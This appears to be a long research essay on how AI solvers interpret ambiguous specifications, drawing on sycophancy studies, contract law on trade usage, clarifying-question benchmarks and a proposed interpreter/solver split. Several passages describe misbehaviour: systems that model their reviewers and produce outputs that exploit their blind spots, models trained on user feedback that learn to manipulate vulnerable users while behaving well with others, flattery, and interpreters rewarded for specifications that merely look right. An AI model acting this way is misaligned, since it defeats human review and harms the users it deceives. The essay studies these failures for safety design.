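A better model of the teachers did not help either. The researchers gave the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's moves more accurately, and it inferred the rules no better. They also proved that more accurate prediction can make inference worse. Their proof uses a small dataset, which is easier to follow as nine requests with two possible meanings, A and B:

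| Meaning | Phrase 1 | Phrase 2 | Phrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only phrase 2 is ambiguous. Suppose one solver has the exact rates at which each kind of author uses each phrase, but starts with equal probabilities for A and B. After phrase 2, it still rates them equally likely. A second solver starts with the same probabilities but wrongly assumes that authors who mean B use phrase 2 two-thirds of the time. It predicts their wording less accurately, but after phrase 2 it favors B by two to one, which is the correct ratio here. Its errors about wording and about how common B is happen to cancel.

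Despite the gridworld result, assuming that the author is teaching can help a solver. Pu and colleagues' ranking of regexes, which assumes a helpful user, beat a literal synthesizer by a wide margin with real people. The assumption was probably more accurate there because participants were trying to get a program to infer the right regex and saw its best guess after every example. A solver has less reason to make this assumption when the author writes a specification for colleagues or for nobody in particular.

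### A fixed reader to write for

In this theorem, "literal" describes a model of the human, not the practice of taking words at face value. A literal robot still assumes that people mostly choose actions that serve their goals. A solver that reads by convention may have no model of the human, or may assume a generic author who chooses words helpfully. The theorem therefore supports reading by convention only by analogy.

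The useful part of the analogy is the middle inequality, under which people can do at least as well, and often better, by adapting to a partner whose way of interpreting them stays fixed. A field's conventions are fixed in roughly this sense, and they are also public. An author who asks for a median and gets an average instead of a price can look up the convention and ask for the "lower median" from then on. If the solver is adapting too, neither the author nor a colleague who reads the request later can be sure what plain "median" will produce, because the solver may have switched on its own after the third lookup. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that simpler robots might be better if people find them easier to teach.

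This advantage depends on authors finding out how the solver read them. Someone who makes a single request may never find out, and Erdős can no longer rewrite his problems. It also depends on the solver's reading staying the same, and an update to a language model can change its defaults overnight. The highest payoff in the ranking belongs to a pair in which both sides have adapted, so a programmer who works with the same assistant every day may do better if it learns their habits.

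### What an audit gains

Kumar and Garrabrant's transit inspectors could trust a design more if the system that made it couldn't predict their approval. A solver that relies on a field's conventions only partly meets this condition, because those conventions include the field's standards for acceptable work. A solver that has learned how a project names variables, lays out tests and words its changelog can also predict much of what the project's reviewers will approve, and it can give them a function that matches the project's style perfectly but does the wrong thing.

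A system that knows only a field's conventions doesn't know a particular reviewer's blind spots, such as never trying an empty list. In the earlier invented example, 90% of approved outputs were good when inspectors approved 10% of the bad ones. That share fell to 53% when the system modeled its inspectors and got 80% of the bad ones approved. If knowing the conventions gets 30% of bad outputs approved, 75% of approved outputs are good.

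A second reviewer can make up the difference. If the two reviewers overlook faults independently, only 9% of bad outputs get past both, and the share of good outputs among those both approve returns to 90%. This doesn't work against a solver that models both people and looks for faults neither will see. It also fails when the whole field overlooks the same fault, because reviewers from that field are then less independent. For example, two mathematicians may both forget that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and a solver trained on mathematicians' work could reproduce the omission.

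Models can learn to exploit differences between individuals when training rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to identify vulnerable users from background information in the conversation and manipulate them, even when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving well with everyone else. A solver that gets only a specification has much less information to work with.

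Most persuasion doesn't require such information, however. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain talked with language models that tried to change their minds about political issues. Giving a model information about the individual added only 0.43 percentage points to its effect on opinions, while telling it to offer facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Political opinions are very different from code review, but the result suggests that a solver with general knowledge of people would keep most of its persuasive power even if it knew nothing about the person reading its work.

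The other risks on Kumar and Garrabrant's list shrink by different amounts. If a programming error reversed the objective of a solver that only ranks readings by usage, the solver would choose the least plausible reading of every request. Its programs would be useless, and could be dangerous in a hospital, but they wouldn't be aimed at producing what people hate. Threats would also be much less effective, because an outsider can't extract concessions by threatening human values that the solver doesn't represent.

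It is less clear whether reading by convention reduces the risks of simulated minds and unexpected planners, because a solver could simulate a generic author in as much detail as a real one. It reduces these risks only if the solver uses something simpler than a simulation, such as usage counts or a fixed list.

Kumar and Garrabrant were also wary of compromise. *Thoughts on Human Models* concludes that developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all. A solver that models what a field approves of but not what its user wants is such a compromise, since it loses some ability to understand people without making a fully independent audit possible.

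### Models that know their users

Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when it shouldn't, give more direct evidence on whether knowing about a person makes a model's output less independent of that person's judgment. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement on behalf of one invented user. The models agreed inappropriately 6.97 percentage points more often when a one-paragraph profile of that user came directly before the message. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone was not the cause.

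All 14 models moved in the same direction, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A long series of unrelated questions and answers about mathematics, science and code reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. The users were invented and the messages were designed to elicit flattery, so these figures measure how easily models can be led to flatter people, not how often they do so in daily use.

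In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then gave several models the students' histories and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from cases in which an online forum had blamed the person asking. They measured how often the models found no fault with that person. Adding a short memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised that rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

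For the three models that changed, the full conversations had much smaller effects, between 2 and 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain part of the difference. Summarizing can also do damage by itself. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found this with three commercial memory systems. In its synthetic conversations, a user expressed a mistaken belief, and a model later answered a question on which that belief would mislead it. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it got right without context.

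For GPT-5.2, the rate on science questions was 1.1% with the whole conversation and between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems. On moral questions, it rose from 5.7% to between 18.1% and 41.2%. The memory systems tended to store the user's claims and drop the assistant's corrections. An author profile built this way might record that a mathematician believes a conjecture but omit a colleague's counterexample.

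But memories were just as influential when the user was right. On science questions that models had first answered wrongly, accurate user beliefs stored in memory led them to the correct answer about 40% of the time. A solver that ignores its author would also lose these corrections.

Some studies report higher rates of sycophancy. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found an average failure rate of 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models. The study used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure shows that such combinations exist and that few models resist them, but not how often they come up.

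The effect also depends on the model's task. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared nine models with and without descriptions of invented users. With the descriptions, the models became more open to the user's position in debates, but more likely to challenge the user's framing of the problem when giving personal advice. The descriptions did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual exam questions.

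These results suggest that a profile does less damage where questions have definite answers, which is encouraging for mathematics and programming. But Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that profiles lowered accuracy on tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge by up to 4.3%, even though the answers had nothing to do with the user. They also took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and tried them under 20 personalization conditions. Only 5.5% of the cases depended on the specific profile, while 57.8% reflected a general tendency that appeared across conditions.

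People may also be less easily led by a personalized model than the benchmarks suggest. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had the results of a personal survey, and some had neither. In a final task, people who had used a personalized chatbot did not accept its impossible suggestions more often than people whose chatbot wasn't personalized. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted plausible suggestions somewhat more often, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

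None of these experiments asked a model to interpret a specification, where agreeing with the author can be the right response. If an author says that "median" meant the lower value, the solver should agree, because the author is the authority on what they meant, though not on whether a conjecture is true. Lean's kernel will reject a false proof, but a sycophantic solver could still please the author by formalizing a weaker statement that is provable.

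### Unusual users and shared errors

A solver that applies the same convention to every author concentrates its errors on those who want something else. Suppose that 10% of authors want the lower median and that everyone makes 20 requests. A solver that always averages the two middle values gets all 20 requests wrong for those authors and none wrong for the rest. A solver that models individuals but misreads one request in ten at random makes about as many errors in total, spread at about two per author. Authors who want the lower median can avoid the first solver's errors by stating what they want, but only if they know the convention and the term for the alternative. Beginners and people from other fields are least likely to know either.

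Giving a model information about a user can make its advice less complete. Wang and colleagues also asked models for advice on behalf of varied invented users and measured what share of the options useful to each user the models mentioned. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of these options without a user profile and 34.2% with one. The options that models left out varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health. A solver that relies on profiles can therefore repeat an error for a whole group of people while appearing to treat each of them individually.

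Errors of convention can spread even further. Under the POSIX rule for two-digit years, 65 means 2065. A solver that applies the rule everywhere will put people born in 1965 a century into the future in every program that stores birthdays this way. Suppose that it writes N programs, and that each has a probability p of containing an error. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of faulty programs is

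√(N p (1 − p)).

If one shared convention makes either all the programs faulty or none of them, it is

N √(p (1 − p)).

For 1,000 programs and a 1% chance of error, both formulas give an average of 10 faulty programs, but the standard deviation is about 3 in the first and 99 in the second. Independent errors produce a small, steady number of faults that programmers fix one at a time. A shared error usually does no harm, but 1% of the time it breaks all 1,000 programs together. Such a failure is easier to notice and trace to its cause. Changing the solver's default then prevents the error in new programs, but somebody still has to find and repair the ones already in use.

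## Learning about one author from records and questions

When a solver can't tell which of two readings an author meant, it can look at what the author has done before or ask the author, so it doesn't have to imagine what the author was thinking. Courts face a similar choice when they interpret ambiguous contracts, and American commercial law ranks the evidence they can use.

### How contract law ranks the evidence

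The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on sales and other business dealings that American states have enacted with some variations. Its section 1-303, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), defines three kinds of evidence about what an agreement means:

- Usage of trade is a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade follow so regularly that the parties can expect it to apply to their own transaction.
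- Course of dealing is how the same parties behaved in earlier transactions, if that conduct gives them a common basis for understanding each other.
- Course of performance is how they have behaved under the present agreement, where one party performs repeatedly and the other knows what is happening, could object, and doesn't.

Courts must read the express terms and all this evidence as consistent whenever that is reasonable. Otherwise, express terms prevail, followed by course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade. Evidence about the parties therefore outranks evidence about their trade. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, on an older version of the rule, explains that the parties know best what they meant, and that what they do under the agreement is the best sign of what they meant.

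For the median request, the usage of trade is to average the two middle values. The author's calls to `median_low` in three old programs resemble a course of dealing. If the author has already accepted two functions in the current program that return the lower value, that resembles a course of performance. The words "lower median" in the request would be an express term and would settle the matter.

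All three definitions concern conduct, so a court can apply them without a detailed theory of anyone's mind. But acceptance counts only if the person knew what they were accepting. An author who tried a function only on odd-length lists has not accepted how it treats even-length ones. A solver could learn this from a log of the author's tests, without a human model.

The Code's ranking is cruder than the hierarchical model of partners and populations. In the model, the weight of a few past cases depends on how much authors differ, whereas under the Code, past dealings prevail over the trade's habits once they have established a common understanding.

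### Horse meat and the meaning of 50%

In March 1930, Roscoe Hurst of Portland, Oregon, agreed to sell 350 tons of horse meat scraps to W. J. Lake & Co. of Seattle for $50 a ton. The contract specified "minimum 50% protein" and gave the buyer a discount of $5 a ton on anything that tested lower. One batch of 140 tons tested between 49.53% and 49.96%. The buyer took the discount, worth $700, and Hurst sued, arguing that everyone in the business treated 49.5% as 50%.

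The trial court ruled for the buyer without hearing evidence. The Oregon Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Hurst v. Lake Co., Inc* (1932). At this stage the judges had to assume that the usage existed, and they held that Hurst could try to prove it even though "50 per cent" looks unambiguous. They mentioned an English case in which 100 dozen rabbits counted as a thousand by local custom, so 19,200 rabbits were sold as 16,000. The judges reasoned that traders who want a trade term to have its ordinary meaning would say so.

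At trial, a chemist testified that nobody could measure protein to within less than 0.6 of a percentage point. A meat company employee with 25 years' experience said that the trade always allowed a variation of half a point. The buyer's manager had conceded in a letter that 49.5% would satisfy a contract for "50% protein", but insisted that "minimum 50%" meant exactly that. In *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co* (1934), the Oregon Supreme Court took the letter as evidence that the buyer knew of the trade usage, and Hurst, the seller, won.

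Convention thus prevailed over both the literal reading and one author's account of what he had meant. That account was weak evidence because it came from an interested party after the dispute had begun. Conduct before the dispute would have been stronger evidence. If Hurst had repeatedly accepted $45 a ton from this buyer for scraps that tested at 49.7%, that history would outrank trade custom under today's Code.

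### How uniform are trade usages?

In *The Myth Of Trade Usages*, the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein (2018) argues that many trades have fewer shared usages than the Code assumes. She describes American trade associations' attempts to write down their customs in the early 20th century. Hay dealers could not agree on whether size or weight defined a bale. Textile merchants argued for 18 years before they produced a set of rules, even though their trade had long been centered on three blocks of Manhattan. Many people knew that a "2x4" board did not measure two inches by four, but its actual size varied by region and by whether the wood was wet or dry. The industry eventually asked the government for a standard, which it got in 1964.

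Court cases seldom provide good evidence of usages either. In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) studied disputes over trade usage decided between 1970 and 2007. In just over half of the trials that found a usage, the only evidence for it was testimony from the parties or their employees. Nobody in any of the cases presented statistics on how often traders followed the practice. Courts also let a usage modify an express term as long as the usage didn't "totally negate" the term, so they applied the Code's ranking less strictly than it is written.

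Kraus and Walt's *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (2000) replied to an early version of this research. They pointed out that the Code needs only local customs, and that hay dealers from different regions argued because each region had its own. Even a vague custom narrows the possibilities. Dealers disagreed over whether a carload of hay was ten tons or twelve, but they could plausibly have agreed that eight tons was too little. Kraus and Walt also thought debates from so long ago revealed little about modern trade.

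Bernstein's survey from the late 1990s is recent and local enough to weaken two of the objections, but not the point about vague customs. Among grain traders around Amarillo, Texas, 72% said they expected their partners to follow unwritten practices, but at first none could name one. They even disagreed about what the shipping term FOB stands for.

A solver with access to a project's code can count how often people follow a practice, which no litigant in Bernstein's study did. It can still look to the wrong community, though, and Kraus and Walt concede that a plain reading avoids this kind of error. But relying on custom lets people write shorter contracts. According to Gillette (2004), this reliance is more valuable where merchants really depend on custom, and less valuable where the customs are ambiguous or illusory.

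According to Bernstein, merchants' own arbitrators in the grain and cotton trades consult unwritten trade usage only when neither the contract nor the trade association's written rules cover the issue.

### Instruction files and definition pages

Many programming projects keep files of written guidance for coding agents. An author writes such a file once, though somebody has to keep it current, and an agent can follow it without modeling the author. The file is therefore a good place to record an unusual preference, such as always using the lower median.

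Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had committed instruction files. With these files, the agents' success rate rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. AI-generated files were no better than no files. The agents followed the instructions well, which led them to explore and test more. On average, the files raised the cost of running the agents by over 20%.

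This experiment provides little evidence about whether files help an agent interpret a vague request, because the researchers had rewritten every task to be specific enough to solve without a file. Their tests also checked whether the code did what the task described, not whether it followed project conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) similarly detected no gain in correctness in three Python projects, but could not rule out a gain of up to about 10 to 15 points. Gloaguen and colleagues still consider the files useful for practices that an agent wouldn't expect.

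A page of definitions can take even less work if a few terms cause most of the trouble. It supplies the kind of information that Aletheia lacked, and a solver can apply it without knowing anything about who compiled it. But it would not have helped with Erdős's problem 75, where the terms were standard and the source omitted a condition.

### Testing a definition

A written definition can be wrong, so contributors to *Formal Conjectures* add small statements that should be provable if a definition means what they intended. The collection contains 2,144 of these tests, along with 608 basic facts about new definitions. Together they make up more than a third of its statements.

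For polynomials with only odd coefficients, one test could check that 1 + x qualifies. The earlier faulty definition would fail this test because it also required the coefficient of x² to be odd. Lean can prove many tests automatically, so the author's main work is thinking of cases worth checking. But two different concepts may agree on every case the author thinks of, and then the tests won't show that the definition describes the wrong one.

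A programmer can require that `median([1, 3, 5, 7])` return 3. A solver can pass this test without a model of the programmer, but it needs one to infer why they chose that list.

### Asking the author

Files, definitions and tests cover what an author thought to write down, but questions can fill gaps that the author never noticed. In *Ambig-SWE*, the 2025 experiment with shortened bug reports, all six models did better when they could question a simulated user. Studies from 2026 give a clearer idea of how much of the lost performance models can recover by asking questions.

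In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client that had the full requirements. The agent then had to write the software without further help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used 250 bug reports with missing information. One model asked the questions, and another, Seed OSS 36B, wrote the code. The researchers compared GPT-5's questions with those of Clariti, a much smaller model they had trained to ask questions.

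The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between incomplete and complete requirements the questions closed.

| Study | Model | No questions | With questions | Complete requirements | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0% | 49.0% | 75.0% | 62% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5.0% | 39.0% | 71.0% | 52% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Seed OSS, questions from GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
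| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Seed OSS, questions from Clariti | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |

The starting scores on the Upwork tasks are probably very low because the tests require details, such as input and output formats, that an agent can hardly guess. The answers also came from simulated users who could consult a complete specification. A real author may have forgotten a requirement or never decided on one, so the gains would probably be smaller with real authors.

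*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews other benchmarks in which clarification recovers part of the performance lost to missing information. The benefit depends on what is missing. For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues estimated that answers to agents' questions would raise success by 15.3 percentage points when the goal was missing or vague, and by 8.1 points when the context was. Answers would improve compliance by only 4.5 points when constraints were missing or vague. An agent may not think to ask about a prohibition that nothing in the task suggests.

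More questions don't necessarily help. Clariti asked an average of 3.0 per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had rewarded it for asking questions a typical user could answer, such as what an error message says, rather than questions about the software's internal workings. When they removed this reward, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Asking good questions therefore requires some idea of what people know, but in this case a model of a generic user was enough.

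A simple rule describes when a question is worth the author's time. Let p be the probability of the most likely reading, L the loss from choosing the wrong one, and c the cost of a question. If the author's answer would settle the matter, the solver should ask when

(1 − p)L > c.

In the earlier example, the solver lost 8 points for using the wrong median function and 2 for asking a question, so it should ask whenever p is below 0.75. Finding an old program that uses `median_low` may raise p above 0.75, making the question unnecessary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that c, the penalty for asking, depends on what else the person has to do. If several agents share one person's attention, an agent that searches the files first leaves that person free to help the others, and an agent with other work can continue it while waiting for an answer.

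Being asked questions can also make people less careful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant recommended earbuds, apartments and other everyday choices to 180 people. It asked half of them two questions before answering. Each participant saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. Those who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including the flawed ones.

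They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, one scenario required somebody to install a smart lock within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves. A recommendation that followed the user's answer but missed the deadline would contain this kind of error. Programmers may be less vulnerable than shoppers because they can run tests. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that an author's review will catch a solver's mistakes, because people's scrutiny weakened here even though the assistant didn't try to manipulate them.

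### Answering under several readings

A solver can also answer each plausible reading of a problem, as with Erdős's ambiguous ones, without knowing anything about the author. If the author is available to choose among the answers, the choice shows which reading they meant, but they have to read more than one answer.

Authors can choose between answers more easily if the solver labels each one by what it does. "Returns 4 for the list 1, 3, 5, 7" and "returns 3 for the same list" are clearer than the names of two conventions. But a specification with n independent ambiguities, each with two readings, has 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 when n is 10. The solver then has to cover several readings with one general result, or ask about the ambiguities that matter most. Offering several answers also fails for actions that nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting a branch, because an agent can't both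 delete the branch and keep it.

### Separating the interpreter from the solver

Kumar and Garrabrant's most serious difficulty was that a person or system has to turn vague tasks into precise ones. Developers could give that job to a separate interpreter that knows about people, and perhaps about this author. The interpreter would write a precise specification, and a solver that does not model people would receive only that specification and return a proof or program.

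Existing systems have parts of this design. Vijayvargiya and colleagues separated asking from coding, and *When Should AI Agents Ask?* mentions a system by Edwards and Schuster that separates detecting gaps in instructions from executing code. Neither prevents the model that writes the code from learning about people. *Formal Conjectures* divides the work similarly: people are responsible for the statements, and AI provers try to settle them. Nobody appears to have tested a system in which an interpreter models people and a separate solver is deliberately trained not to.

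The intended benefit is easy to state in symbols. Let m̂ be the specification that the interpreter writes, y the solver's output and A the information about the author. The design aims for

P(y | m̂, A) = P(y | m̂),

which means that once the specification is fixed, nothing else about the author affects the output. The solver then can't tailor a program to what this author tends to overlook. How well this works depends on what the specification contains. A short Lean statement reveals little about its author, while a ten-page brief about a client's worries reveals a lot. A solver that learned from ordinary human text would also bring its own knowledge of people.

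The division doesn't remove errors of interpretation. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 of the 100 tasks after questioning the client, but only 25 when it had the complete requirements. About half of its failures seem to come from interpretation, and a better solver alone would not prevent them. Even after the client had fully disclosed initially hidden requirements, agents across nine models answered incorrectly on 2.8% to 6.4% of them.

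An interpreter's mistake is sometimes harmless. The Lean statement of Erdős's problem 124 originally included an unintended assumption, but the AI system Aristotle found a proof that didn't use it.

Training can also bias the interpreter. Rewarding it when authors approve its specifications favors specifications that look right to those authors. The transit inspectors example had the same problem, but here the system being trained is the one that knows its judges best. If developers instead reward the interpreter when the solver succeeds, they favor specifications that are easy to meet, like the one that a program could satisfy by always returning an empty list.

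The design gives reviewers less to inspect, since a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof. People can also settle on the statement before anyone has a solution, as they did for the Navier–Stokes problem. *Formal Conjectures* already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomial maps, and the Hopf problem, a question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. When mathematicians announced solutions to both in 2026, formal proofs confirmed them against those statements.

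A strict separation would prevent the solver from reporting that a task looks wrong. In *Formal Conjectures*, an unexpectedly easy proof prompts people to inspect and revise the statement. A two-part system could keep this check by letting the solver return a few fixed messages, such as "trivially true" or "impossible to satisfy". Each revised specification would reveal to the solver something about what people had rejected, so developers might need to clear its memory between attempts.

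Some interpretation may remain after the solver finishes. *Formal Conjectures* includes questions that ask for a number, function or set, together with a proof that it is correct. A solver asked which integers have some property could define its answer as "the set of integers with that property" and immediately prove it correct. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, but someone who knows what mathematicians count as an answer would have to reject it.
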